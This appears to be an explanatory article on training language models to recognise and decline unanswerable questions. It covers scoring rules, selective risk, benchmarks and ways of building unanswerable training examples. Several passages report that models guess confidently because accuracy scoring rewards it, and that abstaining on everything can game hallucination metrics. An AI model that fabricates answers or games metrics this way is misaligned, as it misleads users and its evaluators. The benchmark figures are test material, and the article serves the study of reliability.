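# Training models to recognize questions outside their knowledge base

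## What does it mean for a question to lie outside a system's knowledge?

A question-answering system answers questions posed in ordinary language by drawing on a knowledge base. This may be a database, a set of documents, or the facts that a language model absorbed in training, which researchers call its parametric knowledge. People often ask for things that the knowledge base does not contain, and a system built to answer tends to respond anyway with a fluent but wrong answer. Researchers therefore train systems to recognize these questions and decline to answer, a behavior they call abstention. In this sense, a question is unanswerable if the given knowledge base does not contain enough information to answer it, even if someone else could.

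Suppose a reader asks a city library's automated help desk for the Sunday hours of the Harbor Street branch. The branch's record has entries for Monday through Saturday but none for Sunday. The branch manager could answer immediately, but the help desk cannot, and what it lacks depends on how it works.

### The missing Sunday entry in a database, in documents and in memory

Suppose the desk runs on a database. Software translates the question into a formal query, which runs without error but returns nothing. The meaning of that empty result depends on convention, and the survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes the two main ones. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the database does not list is false, so the branch is shut on Sundays and "closed" is a correct answer. Under the open-world assumption, whatever it does not list is unknown,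 so the desk should abstain. Most web-scale knowledge bases follow the open-world convention, and some designs treat parts of a database as complete and leave the rest open.

The reader's question may still have an answer if the librarians meant the record to be complete. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this for language models in *When Absence Is Evidence*. A missing entry justifies a "no" only when the evidence is complete within its scope and the question falls inside that scope. For example, if a sheet headed "complete opening hours, all seven days" stops at Saturday, it justifies a "no" to the question of Sunday opening. A complete sheet of weekday hours does not, because Sunday is outside its scope. The test items come in pairs with the same question and the same listed facts, and only the coverage differs. Models from three families often gave a firm "no" when the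 evidence was partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced this error with the opposite one, answering "unknown" when the record settled the question.

If the desk searches the library's web pages instead, it finds a notice about a reading program at Harbor Street and a page of weekday hours. It can't tell from these passages alone whether no page gives the Sunday hours or the search missed one that does. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions in six languages, drawn from datasets that pair each question with a Wikipedia article. It calls one class "retrieval miss", meaning valid questions whose article lacks the answer. For example, one question asks for the DVD release date of the second season of *This Is Us*. The article on that season doesn't give the date (September 11, 2018), but it is available elsewhere on the web. A question is "unanswerable"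 here only relative to a particular set of documents.

A language model answering from memory doesn't look up a record, so it never gets an empty result. It can generate "noon to five" whether or not any training text gave those hours. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, defines what such a model knows using the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express a given fact. The model counts as knowing the fact if it assigns the right answer a probability above some threshold ε for at least one phrasing. If every phrasing falls below ε, the fact is unknown to that model, though people know it. If nobody knows it, the set of pairs is empty and the fact is unknown to every model. Some knowledge appears only under certain wordings, so a model might correctly answer "Is Harbor Street open on Sundays?" but fail on "Harbor St Sunday hrs". Nobody can try every wording,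 so researchers test a few and treat the result as an approximation.

A model may not know a fact even if its training text contained it. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) maps what five open models can recall, using 1.58 million labeled test points per model in two languages. Nearly all of the tested facts were unknown to all five models, although the facts are verifiable and open training recipes routinely include them.

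### Kinds of unanswerable question

The missing Sunday entry is a missing fact, because the database has a field for opening hours and one cell is blank. If the reader instead asks whether Harbor Street lends telescopes, and the database has no field for equipment, the software can't even write a valid query. *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (Patidar, Faldu and colleagues, 2022) builds this distinction into a formal definition of answerability for knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities. It treats missing facts and missing entities (such as a branch that opened last week) as gaps in the data, and missing relations and missing types of entity as gaps in the schema, the plan that fixes what the database can represent.

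A reader might also ask the desk to book a restaurant table, which is a task the desk doesn't perform rather than a fact it lacks. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call such requests out-of-scope queries. Their dataset covers a virtual assistant with 150 supported functions, and "how are my sports teams doing" matches none of them. It can be hard to tell which queries are out of scope. When the researchers prompted paid workers to write out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results were out of scope, and checking them took expert knowledge of the supported functions.

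Researchers began using invented names because nobody can easily audit a language model's training data to prove that a fact is absent from it, but a name that a researcher has just made up is almost certainly absent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, wrote 2,078 questions about nonexistent animals, foods, medicines and the like, and combined them with two other sets of unanswerable questions. GPT-4, the best model they tried, declined to answer 65% of the whole collection. More recent models still have trouble with such questions. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested a system called Jev on 100 multiple-choice questions about an organ that does not exist. Jev chose "I don't know" 10 times, "none of the above" 38 times and a specific medical answer 52 times. On the full set of 162 questions for which "I don't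 know" was correct, GPT-6 Sol chose it 8.6% of the time with medium reasoning. Neither system was told that some questions might have no answer. That probably matters a good deal, since in earlier work the older GPT-4o went from 3.7% to between 44% and 52% once the prompt mentioned the possibility. A low score on such a test partly reflects how the model interpreted the task.

Questions with false premises are another case. "Why did Harbor Street stop opening on Sundays?" has no answer if the branch never opened on Sundays, but a desk with a full history of the branch could correct the reader. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* includes a similar example, "what harry potter movie came out in 2008". Liu and colleagues count false premises among questions outside parametric knowledge, which seems only partly right. The requested answer is absent, but recognizing that the premise is false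 takes knowledge, and a model that says "I don't know" has missed something it might have known. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) treats rejecting the premise as the desired response, and separates these questions from those with missing evidence and from formally impossible tasks such as dividing by zero.

Finally, there are questions that nobody can answer because they concern the distant future, taste, or matters without consensus. For example, more data about the city's branches would not settle which one is the most beautiful.

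Papers often pool these cases. One family of tests in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), under the name "Knowledge Boundary", combines missing information, fabricated evidence, values that nobody can know yet, fabricated entities and impossible premises. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, study systems that hand a language model passages from a search before it answers. They define six kinds of request that such a system should turn down:

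- requests that leave out something essential ("Is a pet allowed?")
- false presuppositions
- nonsense
- formats the system does not support, such as a photo from a text-only system
- unsafe requests
- relevant questions whose answer is not in the documents

Only the last of these is the Sunday-hours problem. Both works define the categories separately, so a reader can still distinguish them. But a system's overall score can rise because it got better at spotting gibberish, even if it got no better at the Sunday-hours problem.

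### Labels that depend on the system and labels that depend only on the question

Training or testing abstention requires labeling questions as answerable or not. To check whether a label depends on the system, we can keep the question fixed and change the system. For example, adding a Sunday row to the Harbor Street record changes the label. *R-Tuning* (2023), a training method for models that answer from memory, labels each question by putting it to the model itself. If the prediction matches the reference answer, the question goes into the "certain" set, and otherwise into the "uncertain" set. These labels are model-dependent, because another model would sort the same questions differently. A label is question-dependent if it stays the same whichever system is answering.

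The SelfAware dataset (2023) shows how easily questions a model can't answer get confused with questions nobody can answer. It was built to measure self-knowledge, a model's grasp of what it does and does not know, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) still uses it for that. *Abstain-R1* reports that SelfAware started with 2,858 candidate questions from online question-and-answer sites and kept the 1,032 that three annotators unanimously judged unanswerable, for reasons including a lack of scientific consensus, speculation about the future, pure subjectivity, too many variables, and philosophy. The other 2,337 questions are answerable and were chosen from existing datasets because they resemble the unanswerable ones in meaning.

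Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object that SelfAware does not test self-knowledge. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled "unanswerable" whether the respondent is a one-billion-parameter model, a seventy-billion-parameter model or a person, and however much each knows about mountains. Sorting such questions requires reading comprehension. In their terms, a model's internal state after reading a question mixes question-side information (the question's subject and format) with model-side information (whether this model has the fact), and SelfAware's labels depend only on the question side.

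The objection looks sound, and it also applies to the answerable half of the dataset. An obscure trivia question is labeled answerable even for a small model that can't answer it, so the model contradicts the label when it correctly says "I don't know." The dataset is still useful for measuring how often a model confidently defines the happy life for everyone, which is a mistake, though a different one from inventing Sunday hours.

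Models can be much better at recognizing defective questions than at recognizing gaps in their own knowledge. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, which could answer a question, report that it was defective, or report that the answer was beyond them. The defective questions in the knowledge part of the test came from SelfAware. The questions counted as beyond a model were the answerable ones it got wrong, so they differed between models. The paper scores both kinds of report with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the relevant cases a model catches with how often its reports are right. On the knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for defective questions and 29.0 for its own gaps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 69.8 and 4.0 without extended reasoning. GPT-4o scored 78.2 and 66.6, so such a large difference is not inevitable.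 But a good result on SelfAware-style questions seems to be weak evidence that a model will admit to a gap of its own.

Even when labels depend on the model, a detector can do well without any access to what the model has stored. If a model fails on nearly all questions about opening hours, for example, the detector can just react to the word "hours". Invented names lie outside every model's knowledge, so their label never varies between models, and a detector might get them right just by picking out odd-looking words.

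### Abstention and the refusal of harmful requests

If the reader asks for another borrower's home address, the desk should also decline, even though the address is in the database. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this safety refusal, which means declining a request because answering would be unsafe, even when the system is capable of complying. A system abstains when it lacks the basis for a reliable answer. The two are distinct, but the paper's experiments suggest that intervening on one inside a model can disrupt the other.

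Papers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as any refusal to answer, including refusals of harmful requests. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) excludes refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright and covers only questions that have no definite answer. An "abstention rate" from one paper may therefore not be comparable with one from another. The wording of a single response can also mislead. Peng and colleagues point out that a Disney chatbot asked how to commit a financial crime will probably decline because its documents contain nothing on the subject, so the refusal isn't evidence about its safety.

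### Basic terms of training and measurement

Most methods for teaching abstention are forms of supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a model example questions with the responses they want and adjust its parameters to make those responses more likely. For the help desk, the examples would include questions about missing hours, answered with "I don't have that information." In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a rule or another model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly use both, starting with fine-tuning.

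Many systems attach a confidence score to an answer and abstain when the score is too low. Seo and colleagues used the probability that the model assigns to the next word or word fragment as the score. Liu and colleagues instead had models generate a score from 0 to 10, partly because some commercial models do not expose their probabilities.

Researchers often judge a detector of unanswerable questions by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector assigns suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two unanswerable questions, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three answerable ones. The unanswerable question has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

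*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) reports figures in this range for probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. Probes trained on one dataset of passages that lack the answer and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.90. AUROC measures only ranking, and the errors also depend on the cutoff. In the worked example, a desk that abstains above 0.5 answers one of the two unanswerable questions and turns away one reader it could have helped. With a cutoff of 0.35, it abstains on both unanswerable questions but still turns that reader away.

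## When should a system decline to answer, and how is that decision scored?

The best cutoff for abstaining depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose the library gives its help desk 1 point for a right answer, takes away L points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. Abstaining earns 0, so the desk should answer only when

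p > L / (1 + L).

L is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. When L is 1, the system should answer if its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. When L is 0, the threshold is 0 because wrong answers carry no penalty, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining.

C. K. Chow worked out the theory behind this rule for pattern-recognition machines that can reject an input instead of classifying it (*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, 1970). The best policy is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections.

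The rule requires an estimate of p. Researchers can get one from the model's next-word probabilities, by prompting the model for a score, or by running the system several times and measuring how often its answers agree. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, use repeated runs for systems that search repeatedly while they reason. They change one step, for instance by rewording a search query, let the system finish, and use the share of reruns that reach the original answer as the confidence score. This score can be used as p only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right.

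### Coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction lets a system decline to answer some questions. *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) treats such a system as two functions, one that produces answers and one that decides whether to release them. The system is scored on coverage, the share of questions it answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

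Here are ten invented questions for the help desk, sorted by its confidence, highest first. The last two columns give the coverage and selective risk if the desk answers the question in that row and all those above it.

| Question | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday opening time | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| Street address | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
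| Loan period for books | 0.92 | right | 30% | 0% |
| Saturday closing time | 0.85 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| Fine for a late DVD | 0.80 | right | 50% | 20% |
| Number of public computers | 0.70 | right | 60% | 17% |
| Sunday hours | 0.60 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| Start of the reading program | 0.45 | right | 80% | 25% |
| Telescope loans | 0.30 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| Name of the first librarian | 0.15 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

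Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. The average of the ten risks, a simple version of the area under the curve, is 0.19. A desk that ranked all six right answers first would get 0.11, and one that ranked them at random would get 0.40 on average. Low coverage alone isn't a sign of failure, so *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports it together with the risk.

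Under the threshold rule with L = 1, the desk answers the top seven questions and scores 5 − 2 = 3 points, compared with 2 for answering all ten. With L = 3, it answers five questions and scores 1 point, whereas answering all ten would score −6.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, but the threshold rule also depends on their size. Suppose the desk were overconfident and moved every score halfway to 1, so that 0.60 became 0.80 and 0.15 became 0.575. The curve would stay the same, but every score would exceed 0.5, so with L = 1 the desk would answer every question.

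Researchers also score the abstentions themselves. To do this, they need to know what the system would have answered, so they usually make it answer every question once. At a cutoff of 0.5, the desk withholds three answers, two of them wrong. Its abstention precision, the share of abstentions that prevented an error, is 2/3. Its abstention recall, the share of potential errors that it withheld, is 2/4. The F1 score that combines them is 0.57. Abstention accuracy, the share of all ten decisions that were correct, is 70%. The desk also withholds one of its six correct answers, so its false abstention rate is 17%.

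### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A library might find it easier to name a tolerable error rate than a penalty. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows how to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk below a target with high probability. The method needs labeled questions that the model did not train on. It tries a threshold, counts the errors among the answers above it, and calculates the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with that count. It then tries a stricter threshold if that rate is above the target, or a looser one if it is below.

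Suppose the desk answers 100 of these questions and gets none wrong. If its true error rate were b, the chance of this would be (1 − b)^100, which falls to 5% when b is 3%. So the library can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 3%. This bound holds for a single threshold chosen in advance. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will have a clean record by luck, so the method divides the 5% among them. With 128 labeled questions it tries seven thresholds, and the bound for the same clean record rises to 4.8%. On ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering for almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five.

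The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same source as the labeled ones. If the library calibrates its desk in winter and readers start asking about a new summer program, the old error counts are of little use for predicting errors on the new questions. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all answered questions. A desk with a 3% error rate could get every question about Sunday hours wrong if few people asked about them.

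In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang studied when a model should decline to answer if some questions differ from its training data. They trained a model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other datasets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. When it declined questions for which its own probability fell below a threshold, it could answer 48% of all questions at 80% accuracy. The researchers then trained a second, much smaller model to predict the first one's errors from its top probabilities and from the lengths of the passage and the answer. This raised the share it could answer to 56% at the same accuracy. The second model's training data included the first one's results on some unfamiliar questions, though not ones from the datasets used in the test.

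The problem persists in newer models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked open models whether their own answers were correct and used labeled questions to convert their replies into probabilities. Abstaining when the probability was below 0.5 worked well when the labeled questions were the test questions themselves. But when Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, a threshold of 0.75 did worse than a prompt that offered "I abstain" as a reply.

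### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. An abstention then scores the same as a wrong answer, which is the L = 0 case of the threshold rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that this helps explain why models still hallucinate (make things up).

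Kalai and colleagues start their argument with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, can't be inferred from other facts. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that right after pretraining, a model will hallucinate on at least about the same share of these facts as appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. This holds even if the training text has no errors and includes many examples of people saying "I don't know".

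Later training could teach the model to abstain, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable. But developers choose their data, methods and models partly by test scores, and most tests penalize abstention. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

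On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had higher accuracy than the newer GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%.

The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. A prompt might state that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Their experiments used an equivalent wording in which abstaining earns t points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original rule, with a penalty of L = t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

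A prompt can also set the penalty for wrong answers to zero. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its answer rate rose by about 62 percentage points and its accuracy by about 6, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right. Abstaining on those questions was a good choice under any penalty above about 0.1.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method has a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55, and GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also improved. For a stated penalty of 0, the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its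 two answers instead of abstaining. This version also helped, but it doesn't show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

The paper acknowledges as a limitation that people rarely state a penalty for a wrong answer when they ask a question. The right penalty also varies, and a good assistant would have to judge it for itself. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, usually does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstain is also crude, because it leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess five o'clock, but check the website."

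### Do models follow a stated penalty?

An open rubric helps only if models adjust to it. In the *Nature* experiments, the four models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below 0 without the consistency check, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters on 1,000 short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 scored worse than a program that always abstains. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced many more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

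Without the added line, the models' choices were often inconsistent. A model that follows the rule with a fixed estimate of p can't decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one, but one version did this on up to 40% of its questions.

These failures could mean that the models had no good estimate of p. To check, Moon showed each model its own answer, the probability p that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the models averaged 0.04, even though they only had to compare two numbers.

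The models in this test were small, so its results may not apply to the strongest ones, which did respond to the threshold in the *Nature* experiments. But larger models have had trouble too. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%. A developer who needs a particular threshold is probably better off applying it outside the model, to a confidence score calibrated on the kind of questions users ask.

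### Knowing a lot and abstaining well

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers. The company Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, introduced it in late 2025. Models answer difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, without access to search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response. If c is the number of correct responses, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the three main measures are:

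- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and uses a penalty of L = 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct.

The first results showed that equally accurate models can respond differently to questions they can't answer. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku was much less accurate, at 16%, and had a hallucination rate of 26%. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead in accuracy with 53%, and The Decoder, a news site, reported that its hallucination rate was 88%.

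The current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and corrected or added others, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. On November 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard had a different leader for each measure:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
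|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

"Max" and "xhigh" are settings for how much effort a model puts into a question. Fable and Opus got their net scores at the max setting.

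Some of the missing figures can be calculated from the formulas. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 right and about 22 wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 right but only 5 wrong, because it was much more likely to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, but it must have got fewer than half of the questions right, or its net score would have put it in the top three.

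Which model is better depends on the penalty L. Carbon has the higher net score at L = 1, but on the same answers Fable would score higher if L were below about 0.5, as it might be for someone who checks every answer anyway.

### What a hallucination rate leaves out

A model that abstains on every question is useless, but its hallucination rate is a perfect 0% because it gives no wrong answers. An older copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, for the first version of the test, included a case close to this one. It listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

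The net score is harder to game, but a model that always abstains still scores 0. Jackson and colleagues note that this would have placed fourth among the 36 models they first tested, since only three scored above 0. Artificial Analysis also includes the test in a broader index of model ability, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%, all of which a model would get by always abstaining.

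The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. If an improved version correctly answers 30 of the questions the first abstained on, and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%. Fable's 69% therefore looks worse partly because Fable answers so many questions correctly. Still, Fable gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon on the same test, a comparison that doesn't depend on the rate's denominator.

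Other papers use "hallucination rate" for different quantities. Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions. Their SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, under ordinary scoring, show how much the choice matters:

| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Coverage | 36.8% | 97.4% | 0% |
| Wrong answers / all questions | 20.8% | 76.8% | 0% |
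| Wrong answers / questions not answered correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Wrong answers / questions answered (selective risk) | 56.5% | 78.9% | undefined |
| Net score (L = 1) | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini's "hallucination rate" could be 21%, 25% or 57%, depending on the paper. More than half of the answers it gives are wrong, although the first two figures make it look fairly reliable.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines hallucination in yet another way, as answering when the system should have abstained. Its accuracy measure also differs from the usual one because it counts correct abstentions as correct responses. One of its tests has 100 questions, all of which call for abstention. A program that printed "ABSTAIN" every time would score 100% accuracy and 0% hallucination, so this test can't detect whether a system abstains too often.

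## Where do training examples of unanswerable questions come from?

To learn when to abstain, a system needs examples where abstaining is correct. These are scarce because people who write questions for a dataset usually write ones that have answers. The first version of SQuAD, for instance, has 87,599 training questions about Wikipedia passages, and each can be answered from its passage. Developers therefore make most of their unanswerable questions on purpose. An example made this way is called a synthetic negative.

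A good negative (an unanswerable example) has a correct label and no superficial cues that reveal it. Suppose the Harbor Street branch's web page lists its hours as 9 to 6 on weekdays and 10 to 4 on Saturdays, which answers the question "When does Harbor Street close on Saturday?" The table shows seven ways to get an unanswerable example for the same help desk. Each can leave a cue that predicts the label, and a trained system may rely on that cue instead of checking whether the answer is in the text.

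| Method | Example | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | The Saturday question with a page about passport photos | Question and page have almost no words in common |
| Similar passage | The Saturday question with a notice seeking Saturday volunteers at Harbor Street | The page contains no times of day |
| Edited question | "When does Harbor Street close on Sunday?" with the original page | Clumsy wording, or a word that the page lacks |
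| Look-alike written by a person | "Which of Harbor Street's hours never change in summer?" with the original page | Words like "never" that people use to spoil a question |
| Invented name | "When does the Quenvar Street branch close on Saturday?" | An odd-looking word |
| Deleted fact | The Saturday question with the Saturday hours cut from the page | A visible gap in the page |
| Real question that found no answer | "r u open sundays" from the desk's log, with the page that a search returned | The subject, if questions about Sundays usually went unanswered |

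### Old questions with new passages

The easiest method is to take a set of answerable questions and pair each one with a passage from a different question. The "unanswerable" labels are nearly always right, since a page about passport photos won't include a library's closing time. But a system can reject such a pair just by detecting that the question and passage are about different topics.

A harder version uses a search program to rank the other passages by how many words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight, and picks the best match that doesn't contain the answer. These pairs can still be too easy. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, argue that a good negative also needs a plausible answer, meaning something in the passage of the type the question asks for. If the question asks for a closing time and the passage has no times in it, a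 system can decline without understanding the question or the passage. They cite an earlier dataset in which 65% of the automatically made negatives had no plausible answer.

The search can also produce wrong labels. A program that looks only for the exact words of the answer would treat a page saying "shuts at 16:00" as lacking the answer "4 p.m."

### SQuAD 2.0 and its human-written look-alikes

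Another approach is to keep the passage and change the question. Jia and Liang did this in 2017 with rules that replaced names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their opposites. Such a rule would turn "Saturday" into "Sunday". The edited questions stay on topic, but all differ from the originals in the same few ways.

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid people to write the questions. Each worker saw a whole Wikipedia article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that were impossible to answer from that paragraph alone. The questions had to mention things from the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible answer. Workers also saw the paragraph's existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write similar ones. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940.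 A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, and the plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

This produced 53,775 unanswerable questions. Workers earned $10.50 an hour at a suggested pace of seven minutes per paragraph, or about 25 cents per question if they wrote all five. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who had written 25 or fewer questions on an article, because people who misunderstood the task tended to quit early.

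They then read 100 of the unanswerable questions closely:

| How the question differs from the passage | Share |
|---|---|
| A different name, number or date | 21% |
| An opposite ("decline" for "spread") | 20% |
| A phrase that conflicts with the passage | 15% |
| A negation added or removed | 9% |
| A condition that nothing in the passage meets | 4% |
| Something else that the passage doesn't settle | 24% |
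| No relevant difference: the question has an answer | 7% |

To compare the methods, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the same three models on each kind of negative. They scored answers with a version of F1 that measures word overlap with the reference answer and gives full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question. The best model scored 89.6 with rule-edited questions, 83.0 with searched passages and 67.6 with human-written questions. Wrong labels explain little of this difference. About half of the test questions were labeled unanswerable, so if 7% of those had answers, a perfect reader would lose only about 3.5 points.

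The plausible answers also worked as intended. When models or people answered a question they should have declined, they gave exactly the plausible answer about half the time.

### SCENE: a model that labels its own edited questions

Fu, Godbole and Jia (2023), in *SCENE*, tried to get similarly subtle negatives without paying anyone to write them. They started with RoBERTa, a small language model, trained on the answerable questions of the first SQuAD. Such a model has never seen "no answer" as a correct response, so they first gave it some easy negatives made by shuffling or searching. For each batch of training questions, SCENE then does the following:

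1. It hides some of the words in a question, about 29% on average, and has a second model fill the gaps.
2. The question-answering model answers both the original and the edited question from the same passage.
3. A third model judges whether the two questions are paraphrases.
4. SCENE discards the edited question if it is supposedly a paraphrase but got a different answer, since one of the models has probably made a mistake. It also discards the question if both versions got the same answer and that answer is wrong for the original.
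5. Otherwise, the answering model's own response to the edited question becomes the label, and the model trains on it. The label can be a phrase from the passage or "no answer".

Suppose the second model turns the Saturday question into "When does Harbor Street close on Christmas Day?" If the answering model responds "no answer", SCENE adds the question as an unanswerable example. If the edit only changes "When" to "What time" and the model still answers "four o'clock", SCENE adds the question as an answerable example. But the model might also wrongly answer "four o'clock" to the Christmas question. That example still passes the filter, because questions with different meanings can share an answer, and training on it reinforces the mistake.

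Fu and colleagues tested the trained models on SQuAD 2.0. These are the F1 scores:

| Negatives used in training | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 0.0 | 45.7 |
| Random passages | 91.3 | 3.4 | 47.3 |
| Similar passages | 85.5 | 43.1 | 64.2 |
| Similar passages and SCENE | 81.4 | 62.2 | 71.8 |
| Human-written (SQuAD 2.0) | 84.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |

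Training with random passages barely helped the model recognize subtle cases. Similar passages alone closed about half of the performance gap between training without unanswerable questions and training with human-written ones, and adding SCENE raised this to 69.6%. Every method that trained the model to abstain on a large share of the unanswerable questions also made it worse at the answerable ones.

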